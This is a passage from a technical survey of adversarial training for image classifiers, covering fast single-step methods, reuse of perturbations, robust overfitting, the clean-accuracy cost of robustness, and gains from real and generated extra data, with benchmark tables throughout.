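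where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the gradient hasn't changed along the way, v is 1. The more the surface curves against the attack, the lower v falls. SORA keeps a running average of v and sets the largest step for the next batch to the smaller of 2ε and 0.02/(1 − v). At a budget of 8/255, that allows the full 16 levels while v stays above about 0.68, and about five levels if v drops to zero. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and this maximum.

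Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of small medical images of tissue, and ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, attacked | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
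| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The large gap on PathMNIST shows that a method that prevents collapse on the standard benchmarks can still fail on other data. The comparison used a single published configuration of N-FGSM, whose inventors had needed more noise or shorter steps in a few of their own experiments. Teymourian and colleagues did search for better settings for the competing methods, but report finding none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. A developer working with only one dataset might accept that loss.

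Teymourian and colleagues credit both the adaptive step and the variety of step sizes. Their tests on PathMNIST mostly support the adaptive step. Removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice for each pixel cut it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, so adapting the step can have made little difference.

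### How strong a training attack must be

Mądry and colleagues advise developers to train against the strongest attack they can. Wong and colleagues conclude that a rough attack is enough for training, although testing still requires a strong one. It makes sense to require less of a training attack because it only has to produce a useful weight update, with thousands more to follow, while a test attack that misses a harmful perturbation directly inflates the robustness score.

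How much robustness a network loses by training on a rough attack depends largely on the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the methods they compared did almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At 8/255, the best random-start network in Wong and colleagues' table was 4.6 points behind PGD training. At 16/255, random-start training reached 22.24% if stopped before it collapsed, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the gap between one-step methods and ten-step PGD widened as the budget grew, even when training did not collapse.

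Mądry and colleagues had themselves noted that, at small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A one-step attack is good enough as long as it comes close to the true maximum of the loss, but it can stop doing so during training without any sign in the training loss. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger budgets, as did a faster method that reuses perturbations.

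Single-step training with one of the remedies seems reasonable for a developer with limited money and computing time, as long as someone tests the network with a multi-step attack.

### How to detect a masked model

Wong and colleagues recommend running five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each pass through the data, which takes little compute. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, the developer stops training and goes back to the earlier weights. With this check, plain FGSM training at 8/255 reached 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%, about 14 points lower than at the end of the full run.

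An earlier warning would leave time to change the attack. Teymourian and colleagues monitor the angle between the two gradients that SORA uses. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment measure started to fall at about the same batch as the gradients began to diverge, so the newer measure's main advantage is that it needs almost no extra computation.

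Two clear signs of trouble in a finished model are higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images and accuracy that recovers as the attack's step gets longer. A large jump in errors after a small random step points to the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend running transferred attacks, which should not cause more errors than white-box ones.

A model can do well under PGD and still have masked gradients, because PGD relies on gradients too. PGD missed the masking in networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on supposedly robust datasets, but AutoAttack detected it.

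## How often the attack must be recomputed

Single-step training saves computation by shortening each attack. A developer can also save computation by keeping the perturbation from an earlier update and correcting it with a step or two, instead of starting again from the clean image. This approach falls between attacking once and attacking from scratch at every update. Published versions differ mainly in how much the weights change between corrections.

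### Replaying each batch

One backward pass through a network can produce gradients for both the weights and the image, but PGD training uses only one at a time. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses both. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch to the new images.
2. Run the network forward and back once, and keep both gradients.
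3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the image gradient to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
5. Go back to line 2 with the same images and the new δ, until the batch has had m turns.

They also divide the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m, so the number of weight updates stays the same and training takes about as long as ordinary training.

Line 4 uses a gradient from before the weight update, so each perturbation is one update old when the network trains on it. The first time the network trains on a batch, the perturbation comes from different images. This affects half of all updates when m is 2 but only one in eight when m is 8, which may partly explain why robustness at first rises with m. The table shows results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

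| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Larger values of m can lower accuracy, because the network makes fewer passes through the data and may forget earlier batches while it keeps training on the current one. On ImageNet at 2/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD peaked at 43.4% with m = 4. Raising m to 8 reduced it to 40.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 64.4% to 58.1%.

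Later comparisons are less favourable to free training, which has not kept up with improvements in PGD training since 2019. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for free training and 48.7% for PGD training with early stopping. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network and settings. Free training and plain PGD training both scored 44.3%, but PGD training scored 50.5% with weight averaging, which the benchmark also applied to the fast methods.

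Shafahi and colleagues had already found that free training produced less robust models than two-step PGD training on ImageNet at 4/255. Two-step PGD training reached 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 31.8% for free training, but took about 3.5 times as long. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% and still took less time than two-step PGD training of the smaller one. Free training remains in use where computation is the main constraint. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies it to diffusion models and reports results comparable to PGD's or better, with training 2.6 times as fast.

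### Carrying perturbations from epoch to epoch

In free training, the weights change once between corrections to the perturbation. If a developer instead stores each image's perturbation until the next epoch, the weights change about 390 times between corrections on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested whether perturbations still work in later epochs. They saved a network after each of three successive epochs, attacked the saved copies, and tried the perturbed images on the network from the epoch after those three. The images kept more than 93% of their original effect, measured by either errors or loss. Perturbations from networks trained separately, with different random seeds, transferred less well.

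The ATTA method starts each attack from the image's last perturbation and adds one or more steps against the current weights, so the steps accumulate across epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs produced as high a loss as 12 steps taken at once. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched 35 steps taken at once.

Random cropping and flipping make it harder to reuse perturbations, because a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image when the next epoch crops or flips it differently. ATTA stores the perturbation on a padded version of the image and reverses the crop or flip before saving it. Without this correction, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. Training without cropping and flipping gave 41.64%.

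The weights also change fastest early in training, so old perturbations are of little use. On CIFAR-10, ATTA discards all its perturbations every ten epochs and starts again from small random ones, but it never does this on MNIST.

The result also depends on what the attack maximises. When Zheng and colleagues combined ATTA with TRADES, they got 54.50% with an attack on the true label and 52.08% with the usual TRADES attack. They suggest this is because the TRADES attack uses the network's output on the clean image as its reference point, which changes as the network learns, while the label stays fixed.

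| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

One-step ATTA trained 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD, but reusing perturbations explains only part of the speedup. One-step PGD needs the same two gradient passes per update but took more than three times as long as ATTA, probably because ATTA trained for only 40 epochs. The shorter schedule may also have raised ATTA's accuracy, since robust accuracy on test images often declines in long runs.

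The MNIST comparison is easier to interpret because the one-step methods took similar times. One-step PGD training reached 15.8% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack in 226 seconds, and one-step ATTA reached 96.3% in 297 seconds. Forty-step PGD training took 3,933 seconds to reach 96.2%.

In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) developed a similar method that takes one small step per epoch and returns to the original image after a set number of epochs. For instance, if each step is a tenth of the budget and the reset comes after 20 epochs, perturbations can reach full size halfway through each cycle and stay strong for the rest of it. On CIFAR-10, the method cut training time by up to 76% compared with multi-step training and lost less than four points of accuracy.

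### Old perturbations as starting points for FGSM

Jia and colleagues reused earlier perturbations to prevent catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. They noticed that two-step PGD training did not collapse at 8/255, and reasoned that its first step gives the second a starting point that is already adversarial. A stored perturbation could provide such a starting point without the extra gradient pass.

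They tried three sources for the starting point: the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images; the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch; and a running sum of the image's gradient signs from all earlier epochs, in which older ones count for less. They also added a penalty that keeps the network's output similar at the starting point and after the FGSM step, which raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best point in training and at the end.

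| Starting point | No penalty, best | No penalty, end | Penalty, best | Penalty, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch | 43.3% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch | 43.4% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
| All earlier epochs | 44.0% | 43.3% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

PGD training reached 48.7% in the same comparison but took 265 minutes. Starting from old perturbations prevented the collapse when the penalty was absent, but improved on a random start by at most 2.2 points when the penalty was used. Most of the method's advantage over earlier one-step training therefore comes from the penalty.

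Starting from other images' perturbations worked almost as well as starting from the image's own perturbation from the previous epoch. This is some evidence against the idea that reuse helps by preserving information about where each image is vulnerable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method that starts from universal perturbations (ones that work across many images) reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.9% for the prior-guided method. For one-step attacks, most of the benefit seems to come from starting with a perturbation that works on many images.

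Storing a perturbation for every image also takes memory. The prior-guided method used 2.5 gigabytes in the benchmark, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for most one-step methods. The difference is about the space needed to store two numbers for every pixel value in CIFAR-10's training set. Storing perturbations for all of ImageNet took too much memory, so Jia and colleagues used only those from the previous batch there.

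### Training again on uncorrected examples

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the finished adversarial examples from the previous epoch and trains on them again, without correcting them, alongside a full set of fresh ones. Examples that the network still gets wrong are given more weight. This is meant to stop the network from forgetting old attacks while it adapts to new ones, much like the growing pool of attacks that helped in the linear example.

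Adding the stored examples to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.84% to 49.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.98% to 24.24% on CIFAR-100. Using examples from one epoch back worked better than using a longer memory. The CIFAR-10 gain is small, and the published figures don't include the spread between runs. The method doesn't save computation, because it still runs a ten-step attack at every update.

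### Starting adversarial training late

A developer can also skip the attack for the first part of training. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs. They then attacked the weights saved at each earlier epoch and tested the resulting images on the final network. It classified the images from early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. The attacks became much more effective at epoch 100, when a scheduled cut in the learning rate slowed the change in the weights.

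This test alone doesn't show that the early attacks are largely wasted, as a training attack only has to produce a useful update for the weights at the time. Gupta and colleagues draw that conclusion, and the better evidence for it is that networks trained without the early attacks were about as robust. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training partway through cut the wide network's training time from 14.7 to 7.8 hours, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 49.7%, compared with 48.5% when it was trained adversarially throughout. For a ResNet-50, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, 41.1% and 41.0%.

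The switch has to come before the learning rate drops. Switching later lowered both clean and robust accuracy, because the updates were then too small for the network to adapt fully. Gupta and colleagues therefore switch automatically once the training loss on clean images levels off.

In earlier work, Kurakin and colleagues delayed one-step adversarial training on ImageNet by up to 40,000 of about 150,000 updates. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but longer delays reduced accuracy on large perturbations by up to four points. More recently, in *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that starting with a period of ordinary training cut training time by 8 to 25% with comparable or better robustness.

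### What keeps a perturbation useful

The next table compares each method with the PGD or TRADES training in the same experiment, all on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The networks and attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Method | Age of the perturbation before correction | Gradient passes per update | Robust accuracy | Full multi-step training | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
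| Free, m = 8 | One update, used before correction | 1 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| ATTA, 1 step | One epoch, with a reset every ten | 2 | 51.0% | 47.1% | 20-step PGD |
| Prior-guided FGSM, previous batch | One update, from other images | About 3 | 47.5% | 48.7% | AutoAttack |
| Prior-guided FGSM, previous epoch | One epoch | About 3 | 47.9% | 48.7% | AutoAttack |
| Prior-guided FGSM, all epochs | The whole run, with fading weight | About 3 | 49.0% | 48.7% | AutoAttack |
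| MemLoss with TRADES | One epoch, never corrected, plus fresh ones | About 13 | 49.8% | 48.8% | AutoAttack |
| Delayed training | Nothing stored | 1, then 11 | 49.7% | 48.5% | 10-step PGD |

How long a perturbation stays effective seems to depend more on how much the weights change than on the number of epochs. Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations kept most of their effect for three epochs. Perturbations from early in Gupta and colleagues' run did almost nothing to the final network, but those computed after the learning rate had dropped were still effective against weights from as much as 50 epochs later.

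It also matters whether old perturbations are corrected against the current weights. ATTA and the prior-guided methods take at least one such attack step before each weight update, so an old perturbation only has to be a good starting point. Without correction, errors can build up quickly, as they did when Balcan and colleagues made more than one weight update per attack. The stored perturbations that failed on census records were never corrected.

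If the same perturbation is updated for a long time, the model may learn to trap it at a poor local maximum. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this concern about its own method, which trains a decomposition of a language model's weights against an adversary. The adversary keeps one set of values throughout training and improves it with three steps per batch. The paper calls this efficient but "not principled", and evaluates the result using new values for each batch and more steps than in training.

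### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varies only the age of the perturbations. Changing m in free training also changes how many attack steps build up on each image and how often training goes through the whole dataset. Comparisons between ATTA and PGD change the training schedule as well as whether perturbations are reused.

*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) comes closest to a sweep over refresh intervals. It uses a second network to generate starting points for FGSM and varies how often that network is updated. Robustness improved as the interval between its updates grew from one weight update to 20, then fell slightly as the interval grew to 40. But every image still got a fresh FGSM step, so the sweep doesn't show how old the perturbations themselves can be.

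*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) hints that too much reuse may temporarily reduce robustness. Its attack saves time by reusing earlier computations, often at first and less as training goes on. In one run, robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, when reuse was frequent, then recovered to the level of PGD training as the attack returned to full computation.

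A direct test would run the same multi-step attack every 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 updates, reuse the perturbations unchanged in between, and keep the network, the schedule and the number of updates fixed. Repeating the test at high and low learning rates, and evaluating the final weights with AutoAttack each time, would show whether the safe interval between attacks depends on how fast the weights change.

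## The cost in clean accuracy, as measured

Recomputing the attack throughout training makes a network much harder to fool, but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Papers on new defences rarely show how much accuracy drops on these clean images. They report the defended model's clean and robust accuracy and compare both with earlier defended models. If a robust classifier scores 84% on clean CIFAR-10 images, readers therefore can't tell whether adversarial training lowered its accuracy by two points or ten.

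### A survey of 186 robust models

In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel made the missing comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives averages for each dataset and perturbation budget, with gaps in percentage points of clean accuracy. A matched network is an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched network | Gap, exact matches only |
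|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

None of the 186 models was as accurate on clean images as the best ordinary model for its dataset, and only two beat their matched networks, each by about 0.4 points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the best ordinary model but was still 4.3 points behind.

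The most robust CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack is MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust, and the most robust ImageNet model scores 78.80% and 62.12%. These records are not recent, since the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024 when Bunzel compiled the survey.

Some of the survey's figure captions are inconsistent with its tables. One caption lists every CIFAR-10 model as below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%, so the tables are the safer source.

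### How the baseline changes the answer

The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but about 1.7 points below 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for another large network of the same family. The best ordinary models often have quite different designs, so a gap measured against them includes the effects of both design and adversarial training. On ImageNet, the average gap is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model and 9.5 against the median one.

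Matching the designs is the better method in principle, but only 90 of the matches are exact. For another 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related network instead. Two models have no match.

One of these substitutes seems to have the wrong baseline accuracy for CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust model 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of a hundred. Another network from the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The ten models with exact matches average 14.0 points, though they may not be typical of all 38.

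On CIFAR-10, the substitute baselines probably understate the clean accuracy lost to robust training. WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights, has a baseline of 95.34%, while WideResNet-28-10, with only 36 million, has one of 96.0%, although a larger network would normally score at least as well. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also had extra training data, which the matched ordinary networks generally lacked. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe even where a better one was available.

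Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to, by any of these measures. On ImageNet, those published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model at the time. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, 14 points below the best ordinary model at that time. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 87.0% to 91.4% over the same period. Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training networks on more images, and a study of overfitting helps explain why the extra images helped so much.

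### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or at least not get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the schedule cut the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6%, even though the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images.

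| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This is robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it sets in gradually and also affects training with strong multi-step attacks.

Using new perturbations doesn't prevent overfitting, because the underlying images repeat. By epoch 150, the network has trained on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 150 times, with a new perturbation each time. It can learn to classify every perturbed version of those images without learning much that helps with other images.

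The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which was then regarded as a substantial improvement. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD training. They chose the stopping point by accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the result; a developer would need a separate validation set.

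However, stopping early, when robust accuracy on test images peaks, gives up some clean accuracy, which continues to rise while robust accuracy declines.

Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate more smoothly, changing the size of the network, penalising large weights, and altering the training images by masking parts of them or blending pairs. None of these did better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images did, though its results varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

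A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind got better results from altered images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), they combined the images with weight averaging, which tests the network using a running average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones. Averaging works best when robust accuracy is stable from one epoch to the next, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, kept it stable. For a WideResNet-28-10, adding CutMix raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%, without any new photographs.

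### Adding real images

CIFAR-10's images come from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. For *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues took more images from that collection. Most of its images show things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers used a trained classifier to score them and kept 50,000 for each class. Adversarial training on these 500,000 images and the original 50,000 produced the large gains in clean and robust accuracy that Raghunathan and colleagues later reported for robust self-training.

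When Carmon and colleagues used the same images for ordinary training, clean accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. CIFAR-10 already has nearly enough images for ordinary training, but evidently not for adversarial training.

The labels mattered less than the number of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started with 4,000 labelled images and compared adding unlabelled images with adding the same number of labelled ones. The unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement in robust accuracy that the labelled ones gave.

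Rebuffi and colleagues later found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added the 500,000 images. Robust accuracy no longer fell after they cut the learning rate, so the decline had probably come from repeating too few images rather than from adversarial training itself.

### Adding generated images

Many applications lack a large pool of suitable extra photographs, so Rebuffi and colleagues tried generated images instead. They drew a million images from each of three generators trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. The table shows results for a WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack and one further attack.

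| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 86.0% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated images | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| The same, with CutMix | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 real images | 90.5% | 65.9% |
| The same, with CutMix | 92.2% | 66.6% |

Generated images provided most of the robustness gain that real images did, but on their own they raised clean accuracy by only about one point, compared with 4.5 points for real images.

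The generated images helped even though the generator had seen no photographs that the classifier lacked. Rebuffi and colleagues think that generated images fill in the space between the training images. To test this, they took 10,000 images from each source and found the most similar image to each. Images from a good source of extra data should resemble test images about as often as training images. For images made by blending two training images, the closest match was a training image 96% of the time and a test image only 0.3% of the time, so blending produces little that is new. For images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, the figures were 22% and 20%, and most of the rest resembled other generated images.

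On a smaller network, images from the diffusion model raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points. The two other kinds of generator produced less varied images and raised it by less than two points. Training that network on a million diffusion images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training it on the 50,000 original images alone.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) made further gains by generating images with a newer, better diffusion model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which is 4.6 and 8.0 points above the previous best. Their models outperformed the earlier ones trained with outside photographs, without using any themselves.

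More recent work uses the internal representations of diffusion models as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to bring its own representation of an image closer to the diffusion model's. The diffusion model's representations are partly robust, and the extra training signal improved adversarial training on every dataset tested.

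### Scaling laws and an estimated ceiling

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how much further larger networks and more images could extend these gains. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images from seven generators of different quality. In nearly all runs, they used each image only once, so robust overfitting from repeated images could not distort the results.

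They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

loss = A / N^α + B (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E (1 + FID)^κ

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and is 0 when they match. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. A larger network shrinks the A term and more images shrink the B term. The E term falls only when the images get better, and even with perfect images it does not fall below E.

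The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. According to it, the network's size and the number of images should increase at roughly the same rate when the images are good, and more of the computation should go into the network when the images are poor. They used more computation than earlier work to train a network on 300 million generated images, and it reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse modifies this network.

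Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Getting close to that with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. They estimate this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and a better training method would change the constants. But a separate result suggests a similar limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also get only about 90% of all AutoAttack images right. In the rest, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer recognized one attacked horse as a horse.

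This study was small, and it used attacks on a robust network, which other researchers have found mislead people more than attacks on ordinary networks do. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes the correct answer for CIFAR-10's tiny images. If it sometimes does, a model would have to disagree with people on those images to get a perfect robustness score.

The formula predicts the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, and does not forecast clean accuracy separately. The ceiling is therefore little help in estimating how much clean accuracy a network at that level would have to lose.

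### Attempts in 2026 to shrink the cost

Four papers from 2026 present methods meant to keep more clean accuracy without relying on more images. *Robust Alignment*, from April, builds on the finding by Wang and colleagues that weak perturbations are enough for images that a model can barely classify correctly. The full method also takes two altered versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its output on the blend matches a blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

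The improvement is small. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% with PGD training to 83.7%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 47.9%. With a larger network, clean accuracy hardly changed. A version with weight averaging had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy among twelve methods. Several older methods in that comparison had higher clean accuracy, including one with 84.1% clean and 49.8% robust accuracy. The new method had 82.8% and 51.7%.

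In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026), Hou and Liu measured how the drop in clean accuracy depends on the perturbation budget used in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five budgets, including zero, and tested each network with 20-step PGD. They also trained a conditional network, which takes the expected budget as an extra input and rescales its internal values accordingly.

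| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |
| Conditional network, given the true budget | 93.9% | 80.5% | 45.2% |
| Conditional network, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |

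Clean accuracy falls steadily as the training budget grows, but the loss is fairly small at low budgets. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against 2/255 attacks from 9% to 77%. The loss also depends on the task. When Hou and Liu repeated the comparison with a news classifier and word substitutions, clean accuracy varied by less than 1.5 points across all levels of training, in line with the earlier text experiments that found little or no loss.

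The conditional network must be set for clean images to reach its 93.9% clean accuracy, which is close to an ordinary classifier's. A developer who knew that an image was clean could use an ordinary classifier instead. With the same setting, the network's accuracy on images attacked at 8/255 is 11.7%. The fairer comparison fixes the setting at 8/255, where the network's clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher than that of standard adversarial training and its robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher. The method did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the conditional ResNet-18 was less robust at 8/255 than the network trained for that budget. Hou and Liu leave inferring an unknown budget to future work.

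Another approach starts from a pretrained network and changes as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (October 2026) found that 5% of the weights in the image classifier ViT-B received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. They reasoned that updating only those weights might make the network robust while preserving the rest of what it had learned.

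Sparse adversarial training was about as robust as full adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was usually lower. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ViT-B scored 96.3% on clean images. After full adversarial training it scored 85.0% on clean images and 41.2% under AutoAttack, and after sparse training it scored 82.6% and 41.6%. Sparse training reduced peak memory by about 15% but took as long as full training. When combined with TRADES, it had slightly higher clean accuracy than full training (87.0% compared with 86.2%), but in most settings its clean accuracy was lower. The paper acknowledges that the trade-off remains and suggests that the frozen weights leave the network less freedom to fit clean images.

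The November study concerns place recognition, in which a robot or vehicle works out where it is by finding the most similar picture in a database of photographs with known locations. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, tested two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Perturbations of only 1/255 reduced the share of top matches showing the right place to 0.2% or less.

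Plain adversarial training reduced clean accuracy early. After three epochs, before the attacks had reached full strength, SuperVLAD had lost 9.5 points on validation images and BoQ had lost 6.9. Kira and colleagues then added an anchor, a penalty that keeps the model's description of an attacked image close to the original model's description of the clean one. With the anchor, the drops after three epochs were 2.2 points for SuperVLAD and 1.4 for BoQ.

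They had decided in advance that a usable model could lose at most five points of clean accuracy on validation images. Plain adversarial training never produced a robust model within that limit, but the anchored version did for both models. The results on four test sets were less favourable, as these averages for SuperVLAD show.

| SuperVLAD | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
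|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Anchored adversarial training | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

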